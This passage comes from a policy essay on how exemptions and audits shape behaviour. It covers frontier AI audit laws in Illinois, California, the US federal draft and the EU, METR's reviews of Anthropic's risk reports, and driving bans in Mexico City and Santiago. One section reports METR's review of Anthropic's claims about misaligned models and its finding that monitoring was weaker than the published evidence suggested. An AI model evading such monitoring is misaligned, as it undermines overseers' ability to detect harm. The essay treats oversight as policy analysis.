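The law also changed some companies' behaviour. Within a month of it taking effect, five software vendors had published audits, although it did not require them to. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. But publishing an audit does not make a tool fairer, and an employer that drops its software goes back to human reviewers, whose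 bias nobody has to measure.

There are also reasons for a narrow definition. A broad one could require audits of trivial software, and the law explicitly excludes tools such as spreadsheets and calculators. The department said it changed its draft definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups. Because the city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies based elsewhere, it has a reason to look at how an employer uses a tool. Wright and colleagues also accept that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on software. They note that regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, though this works better when someone can check the judgement afterwards.

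The law's effect probably depends heavily on who decides whether it applies, because an employer that wrongly exempts itself loses nothing unless someone investigates. But nobody has compared discrimination under this version of the law with discrimination under a stricter one, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

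One proposal would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of employers' discretion over whether the law applies, but it would also require audits of tools that hardly affect hiring decisions.

Connecticut has chosen a definition between the two. From October 2027, its law will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which would probably include the tool whose score the company gave a one-third weight. Employers will still have to judge what counts as substantial, and the law requires notices rather than audits. But it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which may make employers more willing to test their tools.

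New York could also keep its definition and require that any employer using scoring software file its reasons for claiming an exemption. Inspectors would then have a list of companies to visit and a written claim from each to check against what its recruiters do.

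## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

It is easier to tell which AI developers need a safety audit than which New York employers need a bias audit. Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will apply to companies based on their computing power and revenue, regardless of how they describe their software. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. If a company on the list never posts an audit, outsiders will know that it has probably broken the law.

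The term "independent audit" does not specify who hires and oversees the auditor, how much the auditor may see, or what counts as passing. Laws and bills from 2026 differ on most of these points.

### Who hires and who licenses the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act lets the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the audit's results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

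These protections resemble those of Gujarat's old scheme, under which auditors made up much of what they reported. They are weaker in one respect, because Gujarat let an audit firm work at the same plant for at most three years in a row, while Illinois sets no limit. The Act also does not require auditors to have a licence. Replacing an auditor would at least be more visible than it was at a textile factory, because the developer must publish each report, which must list the people who worked on it.

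California has done roughly the reverse of Illinois, which requires developers to buy audits but does not license auditors. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

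The text of SB 813 states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) nevertheless calls these laws "new audit requirements".

Both California bills lost some of their stricter parts before they passed. SB 813 would have created a commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, and auditors who apply for designation will now propose their own benchmarks and methods. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal in a letter opposing the rest of the bill. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final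 version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

A federal draft from June 2026 would require large AI developers to hire licensed auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, would license the audit organisations. Audits would take place twice a year and whenever the director asked for an extra one. The auditors would report to the director and could refer violations.

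The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, would also require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's audit proposal. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate.

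In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators to test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The AI Act separately lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to examine a model.

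| | Illinois, from 2028 | California's 2026 laws | Federal draft, June 2026 | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, twice a year | Signatories agree to outside tests, with exceptions |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | Any company that wants an audit | The developer, from a licensed pool | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts |
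| What does the auditor examine? | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | What the client agrees to show | Framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | The model |
| What is the yardstick? | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | State law, or methods the auditor proposes | The law, and whether safeguards are adequate | The developer's own risk criteria, within the Code's rules |
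| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody in particular | A state agency, which can remove it from the register | CAISI | The Commission's experts can examine the model again |
| Who sees the findings? | The public and the state, after redaction | The client | CAISI's director | The EU's AI Office |
| What follows a bad finding? | The state can sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit | Possible referral; $1 million per violation | The Commission can demand changes or impose fines |

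In all four columns, the developer normally hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The federal draft and the EU rules come closest to Gujarat's backchecks, because a public body could order a second review of the same developer. But those backchecks were frequent, and a power that officials rarely use would probably deter much less.

### What counts as passing

An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules list ten topics that a framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the developer's own use of its models, and require the developer to follow its framework. But they set no minimum strictness, and the developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then add. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance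 by a company whose framework commits it to very little.

The Act requires somewhat more than that. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and the auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations. But an auditor who thinks the framework itself is too weak has no duty to say so.

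The federal draft would add that duty, requiring auditors to judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is a better question, but somebody must decide what is acceptable. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one that NIST, the government's standards institute, published in 2023.

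Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower standard in June 2026. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compared this to aircraft certification and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal and notes that Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024, when it argued that nobody yet knew what standards to test against and that building a trial version was the way to find out.

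The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that experts agree little on what the main risks are or how they might arise.

Some metrics are also easier to game than others, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) offers a mathematical test for telling them apart. In the paper's model, a regulator offers licences whose value depends on how a developer's AI performs on tests. The regulator wants the licences to be worth having only for developers that meet the standard. The paper proves that such licences exist only when any blend of two failing models also fails.

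Suppose a model fails if it gives dangerous help in more than 1 percent of cases. If one model gives such help in 2 percent of cases and another in 4 percent, a system that sends half its requests to each does so in 3 percent. This metric is sound because a system that combines the two failing models also fails.

Now suppose a model fails if its error rates for men and women differ by more than 5 percentage points in either direction. One model errs 10 points more often for men, and another errs 10 points more often for women. Both fail, but an equal blend of the two has no gap and passes. On any test question, the blend's expected reward is the average of the two models' expected rewards. So the regulator can't make a licence worth having for the blend without also making it worth having for at least one of the failing models.

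A regulator could use this result to reject some bad metrics before writing them into a rule. Even a sound metric needs reliable measurements, which depend on what the auditor is allowed to see.

### What the auditor and the state may see

Illinois gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the models or interviews with staff. An auditor that wanted to run its own tests would have to argue that it needed the model to judge compliance.

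Anthropic published more generous terms for outside evaluators alongside Amodei's proposal. Evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own review, including a judgement on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

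Under the Illinois Act, the developer publishes the auditor's report and decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, they again get it with redactions. Even under Gujarat's old rules, the regulator received the auditor's report directly.

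The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. But the state would first need a reason to sue, and the evidence for a suit might be in the redacted parts. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

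Developers have a legal motive to redact heavily. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. New York employers faced a similar risk when deciding whether to publish a poor impact ratio, and many published nothing. A large AI developer in Illinois can't lawfully withhold the whole report, so the legal risk will instead affect its wording and redactions.

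### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has voluntarily let outsiders review its safety claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two such reviews in the autumn of 2026. They give some idea of what an auditor can learn when a developer cooperates.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

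METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would have formed too favourable an impression. State officials in Illinois will be in the same position unless the redacted report keeps the auditor's own conclusions.

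The second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

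Five days after the second assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. The timing alone doesn't show that METR's work prompted the decision.

The reviews show that a reviewer without legal powers can reach conclusions that embarrass the company it depends on for access. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one developer that chose to share its files. A company with more to hide could have legally refused, and Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access. Compulsory audits would cover unwilling companies, but those companies would also have more reason to hire the most lenient auditor they could find.

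The redactions make the choice of auditor more important, because readers who can't see the evidence have to take the auditor's word that a lenient conclusion fits it. Illinois combines heavy redaction with an auditor the developer picks, and each choice makes the other more dangerous.

### Collecting facts and judging them

The word "audit" also covers two different kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes them in an essay on the forum LessWrong. Some outsiders generate new facts, for example by testing whether a model can help with dangerous tasks or trying to break into a company's computers. Others analyse existing evidence, much of it from the developer, and judge what it implies about risk. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage is an example of the second kind.

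Shlegeris thinks that gathering facts about a developer and writing the overall assessment need different skills, and that it's "pretty weird" how often papers on AI auditing treat them as one job. For example, the specialists who attack a company's network don't have to work for the organisation that writes the assessment. He also suspects that, in the most dangerous period, outsiders should gather only a small part of the relevant facts and the developer should report the rest.

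The distinction affects how much of Gujarat's reform can carry over. Auditors there took measurements, and a backcheck worked because a second team could take another sample from the same chimney. A second laboratory could likewise repeat a test for dangerous capabilities on the same model. An Illinois auditor will mostly judge documents, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company has substantially complied. A second opinion might expose gross leniency, but it could not measure an auditor's error as precisely as a second sample does.

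An auditor who only judges evidence can also be misled by false evidence. Illinois forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the state has no routine way to catch violations unless someone outside the company produces at least some of the evidence.

Shlegeris asks whether an assessor should mark a developer down for withholding evidence or give a best guess. Suppose an assessor scores security from 0 to 10, and three developers deserve 8, 5 and 2. If a developer that discloses nothing gets a best guess of 5, the worst one gains three points by staying silent. If it gets a 0 instead, all three have a reason to disclose. But a company with good security and a sound reason for secrecy would then get a score that its own staff know is wrong.

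AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, gave Google a poor score for security because the company disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind employees then considered the ratings less credible, which is a problem for an assessor who hopes to influence a company through its staff. Penalizing nondisclosure seems more useful for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, because a developer that wants permission can disclose more.

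METR's October review took an approach in between, giving a best guess that readers could take at face value and stating separately how little the evidence could rule out. The drawback is that a headline is likely to include only the estimate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would label audits by the strength of their evidence. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A finding that risk is low would deserve much more trust at AAL-4 than at AAL-1, and readers could see this from the label without seeing the evidence.

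An annual Illinois audit that relied on documents the developer selected would presumably rank near the bottom of this scale. The Act requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so readers will learn some of what a label would show, but in a form that is harder to compare.

Shlegeris points out that when a common scale makes companies easy to rank, an assessor can put more pressure on them, but the companies also lose more by sharing bad news. METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers several developers, very hard to use for comparisons. An assessor without legal powers may need to offer this protection in exchange for access, though a state that can compel access has less need to.

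### Objections and replies

The Business Software Alliance argued in August that California was acting too early, because the state was about to lend its authority to a new kind of auditor before deciding which uses of AI need outside checks or what an audit should evaluate. It also pointed out that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for designated auditors and does not require anyone to validate their methods. It prefers that companies assess the impact of their own systems and run risk management programmes.

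The complaint about qualifications is fair, but the amendments the Alliance welcomed made the problem worse by deleting the standards. The Alliance's alternative defeats the purpose of an audit, because nobody outside the company would check the result. The argument about timing is stronger for hiring tools and customer-service software, which vary enormously, than for the few frontier developers, where METR's work shows that useful reviews are already possible.

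Qualified auditors are scarce, however. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the Act's requirements will considerably limit the number of eligible auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers. The firm suggests that cybersecurity audit specialists could learn the other skills they need by 2028. Virginia has ordered a study of whether the state should license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

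A shortage of auditors affects their independence as well as the quality of their work. If one firm audits all five developers that need audits, losing one client costs it a fifth of its income. Random assignment would not help much in such a small market, because the same few firms would keep auditing the same few developers. A public body could still choose the auditor and pay it from fees charged to developers, so that developers could not threaten to dismiss it, even if only two firms were qualified. Illinois will already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so it would have a way to collect the fees.

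Some supporters of audit laws also want to sell the audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, *SB 813*, noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers the bill would create. This is a reason to be wary when would-be auditors help write the rules on independence, though not a reason to reject audits.

The cost looks small relative to the companies' size. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that California's agency expected a 2025 version of the auditor register to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If an audit cost a developer $5 million (an invented figure), that would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois Act could cover and a much smaller share for the leading ones.

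A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. At the hypothetical audit price, skipping the audit would be cheaper than complying. The fines alone might not deter a leading company from doing so, but bad publicity probably would.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because an auditor's files could contain security weaknesses or methods that a rival or a foreign government would want. To prevent leaks, Illinois lets developers confine auditors to a reading room and forbid them to keep copies, but these restrictions make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. Under SB 813, California must consider suspending a designated auditor for failing to keep adequate documentation. A firm working under both laws would have to follow its Illinois client's restrictions without endangering its California designation.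 One solution would be for the developer to store the auditor's complete working papers on its own premises and open them to a second auditor chosen by the state.

Companies also object to separate audits for different governments. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by letting the state agency designate a federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that complies with the designated law then counts as complying with the Illinois one. SB 813 similarly requires California to accept reports that companies prepared for other purposes, where practicable. These provisions save money, but the effect of the Illinois one depends heavily on how the agency defines "equivalent". If the agency accepted a weaker federal audit, it would lower the standard in Illinois without a vote in the state legislature.

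The worst outcome would be an audit that made developers less careful. The Transparency Coalition expects auditors' concern for their reputations to prevent this, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts. But Andersen collapsed only after the fraud came to light. With frontier AI, the event that exposes a bad audit could be the catastrophe the audit was meant to prevent. And in Gujarat, a reputation for leniency won auditors more business.

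Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. The Alliance fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits as a legal defence. Such audits might also protect companies that should be held liable.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and cuts its expected lawsuit payments by $12 million. The developer buys it. Now suppose a clean audit halves the developer's expected payments, and the auditor doesn't check for this safeguard. The safeguard then saves only $6 million, so the developer drops it, and the audit has increased the risk. If the auditor instead refuses to give a clean report without the safeguard, the developer has an extra reason to keep it.

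These figures are invented, and no study has measured how courts or developers respond to AI audits. But the two cases would be a true reversal, which the Gujarat experiment did not find, and the deciding factor would be the standard the auditors apply. California has largely let auditors choose that standard, and the developers they audit will pay them.

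## Driving restrictions in Mexico City and Santiago: what the rule exempts

The audit studies found details that decided whether a policy worked, but no version that did measurable harm. Economists often cite Mexico City's 1989 driving ban as a policy that made things worse. It kept almost every car off the road one weekday a week, and several studies concluded that it left the city with more cars and no cleaner air. Santiago had a similar ban, but in 1992 the government exempted new cars with catalytic converters, which make exhaust less toxic, and drivers there moved to cleaner cars.

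Together the two cities look like the reversal that the audit studies lacked. The evidence from Mexico City is weaker than its reputation, however.

### Mexico City's ban

Hoy No Circula ("this one does not circulate today") began in November 1989. It banned driving each car between 5 am and 10 pm on one weekday, determined by the last digit of its number plate. Resources' *Driving restriction and air quality in Mexico City* puts the number of vehicles covered at 2.3 million, so the ban should have removed 460,000 from the streets each weekday. According to Eskeland and Feyzioglu (1997), most people thought compliance was high because the police were visible and the fines heavy.

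The ban applied to cars, not drivers, so Eskeland and Feyzioglu describe each car as a set of "driving permits" for four of the five weekdays. A household that wanted to drive every weekday could buy a second car whose plate was banned on a different day. The two cars together had eight permits a week, three more than the household needed, so it could end up driving more than before the ban. The extra cars were mostly used ones from other parts of the country, which tended to pollute more. Taxis were exempt and among the dirtiest vehicles in the city, so a driver who took one on the banned day could also add to pollution.

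Eskeland and Feyzioglu used data from the years before the ban to build a model of the city's petrol consumption. Consumption after the ban was higher than the model predicted, and they concluded that the ban had increased total driving.

Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, fitted a smooth trend through hourly readings from pollution monitors and looked for a sudden change when the ban began. He found no evidence that any pollutant declined. Pollution at weekends and late at night rose relative to weekdays, which suggests that people moved some trips to hours when the ban did not apply. He applied the same method to vehicle registrations and found a jump of about 20 percent.

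Gallego, Montero and Salas (2013) found that air quality improved at first, but that the gain disappeared within a year. *Adopting a cleaner technology* (Barahona, Gallego and Montero, 2015) reports that they also found an increase in the number of cars, though a smaller one than Davis had estimated. One would expect this pattern if households needed some months to find and pay for a second car. Anyone evaluating the ban after the first few weeks would have called it a success. But the long-run result is less certain than the early one, because over a longer period, more other changes in the city could explain it.

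### Santiago's exemption

Santiago's restrictions began in 1986 as an emergency measure that banned a fifth of cars on days when officials expected severe pollution. By 1990 each car was banned one weekday a week from March to September, the months when the city's air is worst. The 1992 reform required every new car from 1993 to have a catalytic converter to drive in Santiago, and it exempted cars with converters from the weekly ban, which still applied to older cars.

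Barahona, Gallego and Montero (2019), in *Vintage-specific driving restrictions*, studied how Santiago's exemption affected the mix of cars. A 1992 car and a 1993 car are nearly the same age and quality, but Santiago banned the 1992 car one day a week and exempted the 1993 car. If the exemption affected what people bought, Santiago should have fewer 1992 cars for each 1993 car than places that had no ban.

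The researchers used vehicle permits from 332 of Chile's 346 municipalities in 2006, the first year with data. Where a municipality outside Santiago had one 1993 car for each 1992 car, a similar municipality in Santiago had more than three. They found no such difference between 1991 and 1992 cars, or between 1993 and 1994 cars. Richer places had newer cars, but the effect of income rose smoothly from one model year to the next, so Santiago's wealth can't explain the jump between 1992 and 1993 cars. The rule that new cars must have converters can't easily explain it either, since it gave nobody a reason to get rid of a 1992 car.

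In newspaper advertisements from 1988 to 2000, used cars with a converter were also priced about 6.5 percent higher than comparable cars without one. The premium was larger for expensive models, whose owners would presumably pay more to drive every day.

The researchers estimate from the change in the mix of cars that the reform cut carbon monoxide from cars in Santiago by 20 to 27 percent in 2006, and hydrocarbons by 13 to 20 percent. Many of the old cars went to other parts of Chile and polluted there instead. Exhaust does almost nine times as much damage in Santiago as elsewhere in the country, so the researchers still find a net reduction in harm of 15 to 21 percent for carbon monoxide and 10 to 16 percent for hydrocarbons. These are rough calculations from inspection readings and average mileage, not measurements of the air, and they assume that the reform didn't change the total number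 of cars in Chile.

### One household under each rule

Suppose a household has one old car, which it drives every weekday and which emits 10 units of pollution a day, or 50 a week. Losing one day's driving a week costs the household $400 a year in inconvenience. A second old car would cost $300 a year and emit 12 units a day. Replacing the old car with a newer one that has a converter would cost $250 a year and cut emissions to 1 unit a day. (The sums are invented, but a converter can cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by about 90 percent.)

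| Choice | Yearly cost in Mexico City, 1989 | Yearly cost in Santiago, after 1992 | Weekly pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old car and obey the ban | $400 | $400 | 40 |
| Add a second old car | $300 | $300 | 52 or more |
| Replace the old car with a newer one | $650 | $250 | 4 in Mexico City, 5 in Santiago |

In Mexico City the household buys the second old car. A newer car would also be banned one day a week, so the household would pay $250 for it and still have the $400 inconvenience. Pollution rises from 50 units to 52 if the family drives the second car only on the day the first is banned, and to 88 if they also drive it on the other three days it is allowed. In Santiago the household buys the newer car and pollution falls to 5, although someone else may now be driving the old one.

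If the newer car cost $350 a year instead of $250, the household would buy the second old car in Santiago too. The exemption works only for households that would pay less for a newer, cleaner car than for a second old one.

### Why a uniform ban can slow the replacement of old cars

A ban on all cars can do harm even if nobody buys a second one. In the model that Barahona and colleagues built of Chile's car market, each household has at most one car and chooses how old it is and how far to drive it. Households differ in how much they value quality. A household picks the newer of two cars if the extra value it gets from driving it exceeds the extra cost:

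value of newer car − value of older car > cost of newer car − cost of older car

A driving ban makes a car less valuable to its owner by preventing some trips. Suppose driving a newer car is worth $3,000 a year to a household, driving an older one is worth $2,000, and the newer one costs $950 more a year. The household picks the newer car because it gains $1,000 in value for $950. If a ban on all cars removes a tenth of the value of driving, the newer car is worth $2,700 and the older one $1,800. The gain is then only $900, so the household picks the older car. If the ban exempts the newer car, the gain is $3,000 minus $1,800, or $1,200. That is $250 more than the extra cost, so the household picks the newer car.

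A uniform ban most reduces the value of the cars that people value most, which are usually the newest and cleanest. In the model's simulations, it reduces new-car sales and keeps old cars in use for longer.

The researchers compared several policies with an ideal tax on each car's actual emissions, which regulators cannot measure accurately enough to tax. A uniform ban of one day a week caused a loss to society equal to 92 percent of the gain from the ideal tax. That loss includes the trips people gave up, so it does not measure the change in pollution alone. Banning only cars at least 16 years old achieved 51 percent of the ideal gain. A yearly fee based on each car's pollution achieved 79 percent, but governments in poorer countries have tended to prefer bans to fees.

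The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The estimated gain from a well-designed restriction was 80 percent of the ideal gain in the 2015 draft, and the estimated loss from a uniform ban was 153 percent in Barahona, Gallego and Montero's 2017 draft. The ranking of the two designs stayed the same across drafts.

In the model, the best restriction bans the oldest cars completely and leaves the rest unrestricted. A one-day ban on old cars, like Santiago's, stops some useful trips without pushing every owner to switch to an exempt car. Paris came close to a complete ban in 2016, when it barred cars built before 1997 from the city on weekdays between 8 am and 8 pm.

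### The dispute over second cars

In *Who drives, where, and when?*, Guerra and Reyes (2021) reviewed 235 papers that mention number-plate restrictions. Of these, 145 referred to people buying second cars, often as an established fact, but only nine tested whether this happened. Guerra and Reyes found no strong evidence in any of the nine that second cars substantially undermine the restrictions.

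Besides their model of petrol consumption, Eskeland and Feyzioglu built a model of households' decisions. It predicted that the ban would lead some households to buy an extra car but slightly more to get rid of one, since a car is worth less if its owner can't use it every day. Eskeland and Feyzioglu set this result aside because sales of used cars had risen and most observers believed that households were buying. Kreindler (2016) is among those who criticise that decision, and adds that the ban could still have been effective even if some drivers did buy second cars.

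The finding on petrol has problems too. The ban coincided with the end of almost a decade of recession, and people would have driven more anyway as the economy recovered. The model's only measure of prosperity was the number of international phone calls. When Davis tested petrol sales with his own method, he found a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Guerra and Reyes also repeated Davis's test of vehicle registrations, using the same kind of data for places without a ban. They estimated that registrations jumped by about 22 percent in Mexico City. But registrations also jumped by about 20 percent in Aguascalientes, 18 percent in Querétaro and 17 percent in Puebla, and by 18 percent nationwide. The economic recovery is a more likely explanation than a rule that applied in one city.

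This removes the best evidence for a large second-car response, but it doesn't show that there was none. The test uses 30 yearly figures, and under the most cautious of Guerra and Reyes's methods, its margin of error runs from a fall in registrations to a rise of more than 50 percent. They point out that only 1.2 percent of households in Mexico City own two or more cars likely to be subject to the ban. But that figure comes from a 2017 study, long after the city began exempting cleaner cars, so it is weak evidence of what households did in 1990.

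A fairly small number of second cars could also have cancelled the ban's benefit. The less driving a ban prevents, the fewer second cars it takes to make the ban harmful. Suppose 100 households each did five days' worth of driving a week, for a total of 500. If the ban stopped a full day's driving in each, 25 of them would have to buy a second car, and use both cars on every permitted day, to bring the total back to 500. But if most households moved the banned day's trips to other days, so that each lost only a quarter of a day's driving on average, eight second cars would be enough.

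Economists have not settled whether Mexico City's driving restrictions led drivers to buy additional, dirtier cars. Montero, Sepulveda and Basso (2024) still call the city the best documented case of this. Montero co-wrote one of the studies on which that claim relies.

We can be more confident that the 1989 ban did not clean the air for long. Of the 40 papers in the review that measure effects on pollution or congestion, 20 found a reduction, nine found none or an increase, and eleven had mixed results. None of the five that cover Mexico City found a lasting improvement. Fourteen of the 20 papers that found a reduction cover Beijing, where people eventually had to win a lottery with poor odds to buy a car, so a second car was hard to get.

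Mexico City's ban has not been shown to have increased pollution, so the two cities don't demonstrate a true reversal. Even so, what the rule exempts was probably decisive. The Santiago comparison clearly shows that the exemption changed which cars people owned, and this finding doesn't depend on what happened in Mexico. In their 2015 draft, Barahona and colleagues also found no sign in household surveys that Santiago's residents were buying second cars to avoid the ban. But the surveys date from 1998 and 2006, so they can't show whether people had done so before the exemption.

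### Later changes to the exemptions

Mexico City began exempting newer cars with catalytic converters in 1997. By 2017 the rule had three tiers: cars less than eight years old faced no ban, those aged eight to twelve were banned one weekday a week and every other Saturday, and older cars were banned on more days. An owner could move a car to a better tier for six months by passing an emissions test. The test lets a well-maintained old car escape the ban, but it also gives owners a strong reason to look for a lenient tester, which drivers in New York and Chile were able to find.

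About two-thirds of the vehicles on Mexico City's roads are now exempt. Guerra and Reyes found that wealthier people are more likely to drive the exempt cars, often at peak hours in the most congested parts of the city. An exemption for clean cars may therefore help reduce pollution but do little to reduce traffic.

By 2017, Santiago's exemption no longer had any effect, because almost no cars from 1992 or earlier were left. Since 2018, the government has applied the weekly ban to cars from 2011 and earlier. In *On the geography of vintage-specific restrictions*, Fardella, Barahona and colleagues (2023) found that many of the newly restricted cars left the city, as restricted cars had in the 1990s. They found no such change in the richest municipalities, probably because households there often had another car they could use. Some cars went only as far as the outskirts, and people could still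 drive them into Santiago, but in the researchers' model this was not enough to undo the benefit.

### How exemptions steer behaviour

Mexico City and Santiago both banned driving on one weekday. People who want to avoid a restriction usually choose the cheapest legal way to do so. In Mexico City in 1989 that meant buying another car of any age, while in Santiago after 1992 it often meant buying a cleaner car, which the rule exempted. Of the two rules, only Santiago's made the cheapest way to avoid it less polluting than the driving it restricted.

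Lawmakers can check for this before a rule takes effect by listing what someone could do to fall outside it, how difficult or expensive each option would be, and how much harm it would cause. An exemption does the most good when the only easy way to qualify is to do what lawmakers wanted. New York City's hiring law would do badly on this check, because an employer can escape the audit by reweighting a score. Lawmakers can apply the same check to laws that exempt AI developers below a certain level of computing power or revenue.

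## Chip, compute and revenue thresholds in AI rules

A *threshold* is a level, such as an amount of revenue or computing power, above which a rule applies. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, a firm that hired its fiftieth worker had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, and needed a formal plan before laying off ten or more people. In French tax data, firms cluster at 49 employees, and far fewer have 50.

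*Bunching* occurs when firms or products gather just on the lightly regulated side of a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules cost a firm €20,000 a year once it has 50 employees, and that each worker after the forty-ninth adds €2,000 to its yearly profit. Hiring the fiftieth worker leaves the firm €18,000 a year worse off, and it breaks even only at 59 employees. A firm that would otherwise want 54 employees therefore stays at 49.

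*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. Using data from 1995 to 2007, it found that the burden was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. It estimated GDP losses of 3.4 percent with wages as rigid as France's, and 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The bunching is clear in the data, but these totals come from a model and depend heavily on the assumption about wages. They also exclude any benefit to employees from the works councils and safety committees.

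Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) found that much of the bunching at 49 employees came from firms under-reporting their headcount. A threshold can therefore change what companies report without changing what they do, especially if nobody else measures the quantity being reported.

### Chips designed around an export rule

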